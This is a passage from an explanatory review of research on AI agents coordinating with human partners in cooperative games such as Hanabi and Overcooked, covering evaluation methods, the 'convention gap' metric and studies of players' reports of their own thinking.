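Hayler and colleagues' remedy was a short set of principles that independent developers could agree to include in their agents' instructions. The main principle was to avoid any convention that an equally good alternative could replace. Models given this instruction consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. However, the instruction made them too cautious in games where they needed to develop a convention during play, and it did little to improve most of the written policies.

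Better models and revision explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, even GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt policies beat the best reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten games or kitchens. But a more capable model doesn't always coordinate better. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote policies that worked well together in the test-time kitchens, yet when it played Cat & Dog directly, it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

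Differences between the games may explain some of this. In Cat & Dog, a wrong guess about the partner's convention ends the game, whereas in Overcooked V2, a cook who sees the wrong ingredient go into the pot can change the signal. The newer methods may therefore be better at repairing misunderstandings than at avoiding them, which would make them less reliable in tasks where the first mistake has serious consequences.

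### How much human data do these methods use?

Fictitious Co-Play trains without human games, but Strouse and colleagues chose which agents to try with people partly by testing them with partners that included a model trained to imitate human players. Other-Play needs people to specify which differences are arbitrary. Off-Belief Learning needs neither human games nor that specification, but its training requires a simulator that can replay the game from invented histories.

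Language models depend on people far more, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. This may include strategy guides, discussions of games and the benchmarks' source code. When Chirra and colleagues questioned four models about the Level 1 conventions without giving them the guide, the models scored 83 to 89 per cent. They scored lower, from 42 to 75 per cent, when applying the conventions to worked examples.

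Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results in Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and no model could draw one exactly. In two new kitchens designed by Chirra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 66 and 77 points in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play.

General knowledge from human writing could still help a great deal. Two models trained on similar text may treat the same signal as obvious, and so may a person. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared background may contribute to the models' success, but point out that people also rely on a common understanding when they cooperate with strangers. This is a fair defence of the models as partners, but their success does not show that an agent can do without human knowledge.

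Written conventions draw on human play even more directly. Hanabi players developed the H-group rules and wrote them down, so the guide summarizes habits that an agent would otherwise have to learn from thousands of logs. Using such a guide, where one exists, takes much less effort. But many teams have never written their habits down and may not be aware of all of them. Recordings may be the only way to identify those teams' habits.

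The coding-agent tests involved no live people. The closest substitutes were the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from more than 100,000 human games, so even this evaluation depended on a large set of human data. Chirra and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence that the policies would coordinate safely or effectively with people in real settings.

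## How is human play used to test an agent?

The cheapest way to test an AI partner is to check its predictions against old game logs, and the most expensive is to recruit people to play with it. At a cost in between, researchers can pair the agent with a human proxy or test it in awkward situations they have written by hand. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a claim that it "works with people" depends on which test its developers ran.

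### Predicting recorded moves

In a prediction test, the agent sees what a player saw up to some turn of a recorded game and assigns a probability to every possible move. Researchers score these predictions with cross-entropy loss, which they also use to train clones. A lower loss means better predictions.

The Hanabi challenge AH2AC2 includes a prediction test alongside its games with proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues published both results for most of their agents, including these four:

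| Agent | Prediction loss | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.86 | 2.12 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning with a penalty | 0.96 | 12.76 |
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 1.33 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | 10.82 | 19.41 |

The clone predicts people better than Off-Belief Learning, which trained without human games, but it is a much worse partner. Its loss of 0.86 means it typically gave the person's move a probability of about 42 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Off-Belief Learning. The clone and the other agents in the table learned from the same 1,858 human games, and ranking these three by prediction gives the reverse of ranking them by score.

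The prediction test hides the clone's problem with distribution shift. After every turn, the test supplies the person's actual move, whatever the agent predicted, so the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes.

The best-response agent can predict human moves poorly and still be a good partner. Its loss is high probably because reinforcement learning tends to put nearly all the probability on one move, which makes the loss very large whenever the person chose a different one. A single human move that the agent gave a probability of one in 100,000 adds 11.5 to the total loss, but many of these disagreements are harmless in play.

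An agent can also both predict accurately and play well, since the proxies play well and have the lowest loss (0.54). A prediction test can show whether an agent has learned people's habits, but not whether it would get through a game.

### Playing with a human proxy

When an agent plays with a proxy, its moves affect the rest of the game, and every developer's agent can play the same partner for as many games as are needed for reliable statistics. Many Overcooked-AI results rely on this test. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) describes an agent that estimates during the game how rational its partner is and adjusts its play. The paper reports a 37.6 per cent improvement on the best earlier method when the agent was paired with a clone of human players. How well such a result applies to people depends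 on how closely the clone plays like them.

One weakness of testing with clones is that they reproduce only some of the ways people play. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared the human games recorded for the original Overcooked-AI experiment with games played by the clones built from them. For each game, they calculated a player's share of the onions put in the pots and of the soups delivered. The clones' games covered a narrower range than the human games, so an agent could score well with clones without encountering some of the ways people divide the work.

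Yu and colleagues tested their own agent, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which is trained without human games. Each of its practice partners has a private reward function, which might include a bonus for picking up dishes or a penalty for putting onions in the pot, on the theory that people often care about something other than the score. They prove that a suitable private reward could produce any fixed way of playing, though the proof doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner.

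HSP and three other agents were each tested with both clones and people, and the differences between their scores depended on the type of partner. In Counter Circuit, HSP averaged about 107 points with the clones, while an agent that practised with MEP's simulated partners averaged 109 to 111. With people, HSP scored significantly higher than all the others, and it passed more onions across the central counter. In Asymmetric Advantages, HSP led the next-best agent by 9 to 13 points with the clones, depending on which side of the kitchen it worked, but all four agents did about equally well with people.

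The tests with clones therefore missed one difference that mattered to people and showed another that did not appear in people's games. The Counter Circuit result is the firmer of the two, because the 60 volunteers were divided among five kitchens, and games with only about a dozen people could easily fail to show a small lead. The volunteers had also spent time exploring how each agent behaved before they played for points, which a clone never does.

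The two tests can also agree. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its agent outscored earlier ones when paired with a cloned proxy, and that 130 human participants also preferred it.

Clones can also get stuck, as they sometimes did in the original Overcooked-AI experiment. If a stuck clone blocks a corridor, the agent's score partly measures how well it copes with a malfunctioning partner.

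A proxy also doesn't learn from one game to the next, so its scores can underrate an agent whose odd habits people would get used to. This happened with the 2019 proxy and the self-play agent in Cramped Room. People learn quickly. In a Hanabi experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teams of one person and one AI scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first (p = 0.009), even though the person had switched to a different AI partner.

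Finally, agents score higher with proxies that resemble their practice partners. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested Overcooked agents with a group of ten clones and ten hand-built models of human cooks. Agents that had practised with a mixture of clones and hand-built models scored much higher with this group than agents that had practised only with clones. The two kinds of agent did about equally well on a separate set of hand-written tests. Knott and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the test group was also a mixture. Training the practice clones and test clones on different human games did not prevent the problem.

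### Hand-written test cases

An average score can hide rare failures, whether the partner is a proxy or a person. A product with many users will eventually run into those failures, and some could be serious. Software engineers address this with unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for an awkward input. Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for agents in Overcooked-AI.

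Each of their tests starts in a situation where a good player would know what to do, and checks whether the agent does it within a time limit. They wrote three kinds:

| What the agent must cope with | Example | How it passes |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual kitchen | Someone has left a finished soup on the counter | It picks up the soup and serves it |
| An awkward partner | The partner is carrying soup and insists on walking through the agent | It moves out of the way |
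| A partner whose behaviour becomes clear only over time | The partner has stopped moving, perhaps because the player has left the keyboard | It takes over the partner's tasks |

To find such cases, the researchers brainstormed, watched trained agents play, and then played with them, deliberately doing things that people seldom do. They developed the method in the original kitchens but designed four new ones for the experiment, in case their tests fit the old ones too closely. They wrote several versions of each case and ran each agent 50 times, because a neural network may pass a test but fail it when an onion is one square further away.

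To check the tests, Knott and colleagues ran them on one of their hand-built models. The model has a limited *theory of mind* (the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends), so it can work out which task a partner is pursuing and plan around it. At its most capable settings, it passed 86 per cent of the tests with unusual kitchens, 95 per cent of those with awkward partners and 75 per cent of those meant to require memory. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent. Because the hand-built model had almost no memory, its 75 per cent suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without noticing what its partner has been doing.

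The tests showed a benefit from one use of human records that average scores alone would have missed. The researchers started some agents' practice games from positions in recorded human games, rather than always from the usual opening. This raised the pass rate on nearly every kind of test. But the average score with the test group stayed the same for agents that had practised with clones, and fell for agents that had practised with the hand-built models.

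Yu and colleagues also wrote test partners by hand to represent people with strong preferences. One of their kitchens, Distant Tomato, allows both onion and tomato soup, but tomatoes take much longer to fetch. No clones existed for this kitchen because the original records contain only onion soup. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, HSP averaged 278 points. Agents that had practised only with partners pursuing the game score averaged between 16 and 23. They tended to add onions to the partner's tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

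Games with people confirmed this weakness. Some volunteers preferred tomatoes. HSP correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot 1.41 times on average, and the other three agents never did. When people chose onions, HSP scored 340 and the others scored between 325 and 344, so its flexibility lowered its score little, if at all.

Hand-written tests cover only situations their writers thought of, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. The researchers also left out situations with more than one sensible action. If a pot needs an onion and the partner is holding a dish, the agent should fetch the onion, but if the partner is empty-handed, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on what the partner plans to do. An agent most needs to infer its partner's intentions in these ambiguous situations, which occur constantly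 in Hanabi.

### Playing with people who rate the agent

Live play is the only test in which the human partner can learn, lose patience or give up, but it is slow and its results are noisy. Knott and colleagues tried it first and found that people varied so much that learning anything about an agent's robustness would have required very large samples.

Researchers usually record participants' opinions as well as the score, because people can make up for a bad partner. Yu and colleagues point out that someone told to score highly may adapt to whatever the AI does. Before the scored games began, they asked volunteers to rank the agents by how helpful they were, and HSP ranked clearly highest.

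*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) describes an MIT experiment that is the clearest case of players' opinions of an agent not matching their scores with it. Each of 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent, which had learned by reinforcement learning, and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer. Siu and colleagues chose them as the best available agents of their kinds, and expected people to prefer Other-Play because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with.

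Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), but players favoured SmartBot over Other-Play on seven of the eight questions that compared the two directly, including which agent they trusted, which they understood and which seemed to understand them. They showed no clear preference on the eighth, about mental effort. Comments suggested that some people had found Other-Play undemanding because they had stopped trying to work with it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one player said.

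Even people who did well with Other-Play disliked it. Three players each scored 24 out of 25 in a game with it, and all three then expressed the strongest preference for SmartBot that the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten less experienced players, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard to do with an unpredictable partner.

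With 29 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in score, and with one agent of each type it could not show that people dislike learned agents in general. A larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), indicates that they don't. It tested a range of Hanabi agents with 241 people, who rated agents trained by Off-Belief Learning among the best. The team's score was again only weakly related to how much people liked their partner.

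Ratings are informative only if the questions measure what researchers think they measure. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two standard questionnaires for this purpose, one about how cooperative a partner seems and one about whether the pair feels like a team. It draws on 409 participants in three studies. In one study, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

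### The convention gap

A score doesn't reveal whether two players read anything into each other's hints beyond the literal meaning, and a rating only records whether one of them thought so. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to look for this in the logs of Hanabi games. For every card that someone played, they calculate how likely it was to fail according to the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average with how often the plays really failed:

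convention gap = (1/N) · Σ p̂_i − (1/N) · Σ y_i

Here N is the number of plays, p̂_i is the literal failure probability of play i, and y_i is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. A gap of +20 percentage points means plays failed 20 points less often than the literal information predicted.

To find p̂, a program counts all the ways to fill the player's hand that fit every hint and every visible card. The failure probability is the share of them in which the chosen card can't go on a stack. Suppose that hints have narrowed your card down to red or blue, and to a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card will fit only if it is the red 2 or a blue 4. You can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in your partner's hand and the discard pile. You drew your other cards after those hints, so you know nothing about them. These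 are the copies you can't see:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the eight copies would fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so p̂ is 5/8. If people played many cards like this one and failed only one time in eight, the gap for those plays would be 50 percentage points. They would have to be using information beyond the card counts, most likely the assumption that a partner wouldn't spend a hint on a useless card.

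Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices openly reveal. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and names its colour meets this condition. A partner who looks for a playable card to point out does not.
3. The player acts only on what the game has shown them, with no outside information.

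The proof relies mainly on the second condition, which means that the partner would have been equally likely to act the same way under any order of the deck that fits the record. The partner's actions therefore give no reason to favour one order over another. With a fair shuffle, all those orders are equally likely, and counting them gives the true chance of failure. In about 2 million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

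So if the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried more than their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues calculated it for games between people on hanab.live, for games between people and AI agents that Markus Eger and colleagues had collected for a 2017 paper, and for their own simulated games between rule-based agents:

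| Who played the cards | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI agents with AI partners | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

In human pairs, most of the gap between predicted and actual failure rates came from cards that exactly one hint had pointed to. These cards made up 65 per cent of plays and failed 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 41 per cent. People also passed over cards with a lower literal risk than the ones they played. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6 per cent of their plays would have failed instead of 5.3 per cent.

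The result for the AI pairs is less informative than it looks, because in 82 per cent of their plays the card was certain to fit, so the predicted and actual failure rates were both zero and could not differ. Some of these agents deliberately hinted at playable cards, but their partners mostly waited to play a card until it was certain to fit.

### Three AI partners compared

The games between people and AI involved three agents that give hints in different ways. Outer points out playable cards where it can, choosing at random whether to name the colour or the number, and otherwise gives new information about any card. Intentional works out what it wants the person to do and picks the hint most likely to bring that about. Full chooses hints in the same way, and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard. The figures below are for the cards that people played with each agent:

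| AI partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People's plays carried similar apparent risk with all three agents, but failed about twice as often with Outer. When someone played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent after a hint from either of the other agents. Yet Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did. People seem to have lacked a reason to trust that a hint from Outer meant "play this".

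All 22 participants who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference between these two agents was not just due to different people playing each one. The order of Full and Intentional depends on the averaging method, so Fukushima and colleagues do not rank them.

People with AI partners sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 72 per cent predicted from the literal information. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5 per cent. People may have expected too much of the AI partners and seen signals that weren't there, although a higher failure rate than predicted doesn't prove that anyone misread anything.

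### What a gap does not prove

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. On its own turns, Full had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15 per cent of the time. Intentional and Outer had a gap of zero but almost never failed, because they played only cards they were sure of. Games between people and AI also had a much larger gap than games between AI agents, but a lower average score (7.2 points against 10.7, scoring teams that lost all their lives as zero).

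A gap doesn't show that the players shared a convention. In one simulation, a partner hinted at playable cards and the receiver played whatever the hint touched, and this alone produced a gap of +15.5 points. A gap can also appear without human players. Off-Belief Learning agents playing with their own copies had a gap of +1.6 points at level 1, where they read past moves literally, and +21.7 at level 5.

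A gap of zero is equally hard to interpret. The partner's hints may have carried a lot of information that a cautious player never acted on, or positive gaps on some plays may have cancelled out negative gaps on others.

Comparing human pairs with people who had AI partners needs particular care because the two sets of games came from different websites and different kinds of player. Hanab.live players follow a published set of conventions, so their gap is probably near the top of the human range. The logs also can't rule out that they chatted or drew conclusions from how long a partner hesitated. In the games with AI partners, two of the 228 participants made 53 per cent of the human plays, but giving every participant equal weight lowers the gap only to +14.6 points.

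Even a well-measured gap does not show how the player came to choose the right card. The player may have reasoned about the partner's intentions, followed a fixed rule that the partner had learned to exploit, or learned the partner's habits by trial and error. Fukushima and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart would require experiments, such as swapping partners partway through.

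## What do players' reports of their own thinking add?

A game log shows what a player did, but the same action can come from different beliefs and aims. Suppose Ben puts an onion down on the central counter in Overcooked-AI. He may be passing it to Ana, who is closer to the pot. He may want his hands free to fetch a dish for a soup that has just finished. Or he may have given up on reaching the pot because Ana is in his way. Ana should pick up the onion in the first case, leave the dish to Ben in the second and step aside in the third. If the kitchen looks the same in all three cases, a clone gets the same training example. One remedy is to ask Ben what he was thinking.

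Research on individual decisions suggests that such answers can narrow down the explanations. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used records of 72 people who thought aloud while choosing between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to explain each person's choices, either from the choices alone or with the spoken reasons as well. For about 60 per cent of people, the best program fitted held-out choices better when the model had the spoken reasons, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). For 69 per cent, the best programs from the two conditions described different kinds of decision process, though some of these differences may be due to chance, since a language model can propose different programs from one run to the next.

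### Shared mental models

When researchers ask players of cooperative games about their thinking, their questions draw on studies of human teams. A player's *mental model* is a working understanding of the goal, the partner's intentions and the reasons for the player's own actions. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, argued that expert teams can coordinate without much discussion because their members hold similar models. Bisbey et al. give the example of a surgical team whose nurses and doctors anticipate one another's needs and know whom to turn to when something goes wrong. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) add that similar models matter for teams that have to act quickly and in coordination, such as medical and military teams.

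*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) reports a test with 56 pairs of students in a combat flight simulator. Each student separately compared concepts about the task and the team, and the researchers measured how similar the two partners' answers were. Pairs with more similar answers worked together better and performed better. This correlation doesn't show that giving two people the same understanding of a task would improve their teamwork.

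### MindCraft

In *MINDCRAFT*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) recorded players' mental models during 100 games in a modified version of Minecraft. The 29 participants worked in pairs to make a target block. In most games, each player knew only part of the recipe and had tools that worked on only some of the blocks, so they had to share what they knew over text chat.

Every 75 seconds, the game paused and each player answered three questions: whether one of the players had made a certain block, whether one of them knew how to make a certain block, and what one of them was making at that moment. The questions were paired, so if Ana had to say what she was making, Ben had to say what he thought she was making. The researchers could then check Ben's answer against Ana's.

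Players agreed about finished blocks roughly 80 per cent of the time throughout the game. Agreement about what one of them was currently making started at around 12 per cent and rose to over 60 per cent by the end. Pairs who disagreed about this had exchanged significantly fewer messages beforehand than pairs who agreed.

Bara and colleagues then trained neural networks to take one player's place and predict the partner's answers from that player's video, the chat and that player's part of the recipe. The best test scores on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, were 0.54 for whether the partner had finished a block, 0.49 for what the partner knew and 0.09 for what the partner was making, a question with 21 possible answers. People got better at this last question as a game went on, but the networks did not.

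The chat added little. On questions about finished blocks, the best network used video alone, and adding the chat lowered its score from 0.54 to 0.44. Bara and colleagues suggest that players can see what their partner has finished and don't need to discuss it. But the networks trained on only 60 games, with about four rounds of questions each, which is very little data for learning from free conversation. The scores also depended heavily on which games were used for testing. On questions about the partner's knowledge, networks that scored 0.49 in the test games had scored about 0.69 in the validation games.

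These networks predate today's large language models, so their scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) built on MindCraft by adding a problem in which an agent has to infer the missing parts of the plan from the conversation.

### ALMANAC and the Map Task

ALMANAC, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, records players' thinking for every action instead of every 75 seconds. It contains 2,987 actions by 50 people working in pairs over 25 sessions.

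The pairs did the Map Task, a classic exercise from social science. One player, the Guide, has a map with landmarks and a route. The other, the Follower, has a similar map without the route and with one landmark in a different place. Together they try to reproduce the route on the Follower's map. The Guide can only send text messages, while the Follower can also draw, erase, undo the last change or clear the drawing. In 13 sessions the Guide could watch the drawing live, and in the other 12 the Guide could not see it. The players had no time limit and took 28 minutes on average.

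Chen and colleagues collected the reports in two stages. When the drawing was 25, 50 and 75 per cent complete, the players paused for 10 to 20 seconds. They said aloud what the team was trying to do, what they thought their partner intended and what they themselves had been doing. Straight after the session, the players went through their own actions one by one, an average of about 60 each. For every action they saw a screenshot and their answer from the nearest checkpoint. They explained the action aloud and then chose from fixed answers, which this table paraphrases:

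| Label | Possible answers | Most common in the test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Team goal | Still working out what to do; building a shared understanding; clear and working on it; sorting out something unclear | Clear and working on it (57%) |
| Partner intent | On the same page; probably understood; waiting for information; misunderstood; no clear signal | On the same page (65%) |
| Self-reasoning | Carrying out an agreed plan; exploring alone; confirming with the partner; sharing or requesting information; repairing a mistake; waiting for information | Carrying out an agreed plan (42%) |

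Players could also answer "other", and a fourth question asked whether the two were on the same page and, if not, why.

The fixed answers reveal more about how well the players are coordinating than about what either player is thinking. "Repairing a mistake" doesn't identify the mistake, and none of the answers under "partner intent" specifies an intention. Those details appear only in the spoken explanations. MindCraft used more specific questions about particular blocks.

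Players reported being on the same page more often when the Guide could see the drawing, but their finished routes were no more accurate. On average, 65 per cent of the squares the Follower drew were on the true route when the drawing was visible, compared with 67 per cent when it was hidden. With only 25 pairs, this doesn't rule out a benefit from shared mental models, but it does suggest that players can feel they are on the same page without doing better at the task.

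### Predicting the next action

Chen and colleagues tested whether the reports help language models predict what a player will do next. Each model received the history of the session and a short profile of the player. In some tests it also received the player's true reports, and in others it first had to guess the player's mental model for itself. Guides could only send messages, so only the Followers' type of action was in doubt. The table shows how often four models predicted it correctly:

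| Model | Visible: no reports | Visible: true reports | Visible: model's guess | Hidden: no reports | Hidden: true reports | Hidden: model's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46% | 48% | 50% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 51% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 58% | 58% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 47% | 51% | 60% | 54% | 55% | 53% |

True reports raised accuracy by two to seven percentage points when the Guide could see the drawing, and by no more than two when the drawing was hidden. On other measures, they sometimes made predictions worse. With the reports, Llama's score for predicting where the Follower would draw fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the drawing was visible, but rose from 0.45 to 0.56 when it was hidden.

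GPT-5.5's predictions of Followers' messages were also uneven. Their similarity to the real messages fell from 0.32 to 0.17 in the visible condition and rose from 0.36 to 0.38 in the hidden one. Chen and colleagues describe a rise from 0.17 to 0.38, but those figures come from different conditions. The 0.17 may be an error, because the other three models improved slightly on the same measure, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.34 when it received the true reports and wrote out its reasoning first.

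The models' own guesses often helped as much as the true reports, and for Guides' messages they usually helped more. When GPT-5.5 guessed the Guide's mental model first, its similarity score for these messages rose from 0.24 to 0.31 in the visible condition and from 0.33 to 0.39 in the hidden one. With the true reports, the scores were 0.25 and 0.33. Writing an ordinary rationale first didn't produce a similar gain, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. Considering the goal, the partner and the player's reasons may help a model even when no player has answered questions about them. This weakens the case for giving an agent people's reports while it works, but the reports could still be useful for training.

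Reports of thinking made a larger difference in ordinary conversations with chatbots. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to note their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply, collecting 10,174 thoughts. Access to these thoughts raised three language models' average score for predicting the user's next message from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point similarity scale. This is probably because a private reaction, such as finding a reply too generic, directly affects what the user types next.

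Jin and colleagues also used the thoughts for training. Where a user had been privately dissatisfied, they had a model rewrite the reply using the user's thought. They then trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to prefer the rewritten replies. It won 48 per cent of comparisons on a general test of following instructions, compared with 44 per cent when it was trained on rewrites based only on what users typed. This shows that reports of thinking can improve an assistant's answers, but the test involved neither the original users nor a shared task.

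### Predicting what players report

The second ALMANAC test asked models to predict the reports themselves. For each action, a model received the history of the session, the player's profile and the player's earlier reports. Chen and colleagues also trained two smaller models on ALMANAC. One of them, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy with the best result from any of the four general models:

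| | Followers, visible | Followers, hidden | Guides, visible | Guides, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal: best general model | 75% | 68% | 48% | 56% |
| Team goal: trained 4B model | 81% | 88% | 37% | 51% |
| Partner intent: best general model | 76% | 72% | 58% | 45% |
| Partner intent: trained 4B model | 84% | 84% | 40% | 47% |
| Self-reasoning: best general model | 60% | 59% | 31% | 32% |
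| Self-reasoning: trained 4B model | 65% | 70% | 28% | 30% |

The trained 4B model beat the much larger general models on every measure for Followers, but on only one of the six for Guides. Chen and colleagues suggest that Guides are harder to predict because they plan the route and monitor their partner without saying much of this, whereas a Follower's thinking stays close to the Guide's instructions. They also suggest that scores for self-reasoning are lower because a player's private reasons may not show in the conversation, while the team's goal tends to.

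Part of the difference may come from how the answers are distributed. Always choosing the most common answer would be right about 57 per cent of the time for team goal and 42 per cent for self-reasoning, averaged over the test sessions. For Followers in the visible condition, the best general model scored 75 and 60 per cent, 18 points above each baseline. By this rough standard, self-reasoning was no harder to predict than the team goal. Most of the Guides' results are below the baselines. However, the baselines combine both roles, and Guides may have answered differently from Followers.

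The 4B model may also have succeeded partly by repeating players' earlier explanations. One of Chen and colleagues' measures compares the wording of the predicted explanation with the player's own. For Followers in the visible condition, the trained 4B model scored 0.68, and no general model scored above 0.25. A model seems unlikely to match the wording of a new explanation so closely. More likely, Followers often gave nearly the same explanation for several actions in a row, and the model learned to copy the previous one. Comparing the model with a program that only repeats the player's last report would help test this, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

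The larger trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, identified Followers' view of the team goal 55 per cent of the time, worse than any of the general models. Training on ALMANAC therefore doesn't reliably produce the gains seen in the 4B model.

### Can players say why they acted?

All of these tests treat a player's report as the correct answer, but players may not know why they acted. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson put forward the influential view in psychology that people have little access to the causes of their choices and work out a plausible explanation afterwards. If players do this, a model trained on their reports would learn what people consider a good reason for an action rather than what caused it.

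Recent evidence is more encouraging. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes or films and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. The reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had done. But individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits measured reliably predicted it. Participants were also reporting a general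 pattern over many choices, which may be easier than explaining each stroke of a drawing.

Misleading cues can distort people's reports of their own thinking. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) discusses experiments in which people explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected. In the paper's own experiment, 30 people looked at an overlapping face and spiral and chose which to concentrate on, while a program inferred their choice from their brain signals. A quarter of the time, the screen then gave false feedback by showing the opposite of what the program had inferred. People who accepted this feedback were more confident than those who correctly contradicted it, and people were most likely to accept it when their brain signals had not clearly favoured either image. However, the program identified the image correctly only about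 78 per cent of the time in training, so some of the "false" feedback was probably true, which would account for part of the confidence.

ALMANAC's method reduces some of these risks. According to *Getting under the skin of the primary care consultation*, a review of studies in which doctors and patients watched recordings of their appointments, recall should be best immediately after the event and with strong reminders. ALMANAC's players reported their thinking right afterward, with screenshots to remind them. But reminders also show players how things turned out. A Follower who drew a line only to try it out, and later learned that it was wrong, may look at the screenshot of herself erasing it and choose "repairing a mistake" to describe what she was doing.

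Chen and colleagues checked players' later explanations against their checkpoint answers. A player's checkpoint answer had an average similarity of 0.43 to that player's later explanations from the same part of the session, and 0.33 to other players' explanations from the same stage (p = 0.0005). The players could see their checkpoint answers while recording the later explanations, which weakens this evidence, since some overlap would be likely even if they remembered nothing else.

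Reports made during the task are generally more reliable than those made afterwards, according to *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, since people looking back may add, leave out or change steps. They are also becoming practical to collect in large numbers. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they solved arithmetic puzzles, and used software to transcribe and analyse the recordings. Players could also think aloud in a cooperative game with text chat, where talking wouldn't interfere with messages to their partner. However, having to explain a decision may change it, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own data.

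Language models are not yet a proven substitute for players' reports. In *ThoughtTrace*, three leading models guessed users' thoughts from the conversation, and their guesses averaged 2.9 out of 5 for reasons and 2.5 for reactions. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) had three older models track what two people believed as one directed the other through a search. The models' accounts often conflicted with those of human annotators who had also seen video of the search. People without the video made mistakes too, which suggests that a transcript alone leaves out much of what an observer needs.

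### From prediction to partnership

The ALMANAC results come from only six test sessions. Each combination of role and visibility has only three people, so one unusual player could change a score considerably. Chen and colleagues also chose test sessions whose mix of actions and labels resembled the training sessions, so the results may overstate how well the models would predict new pairs. All the sessions used the same task, and most people who completed the background survey were under 35.

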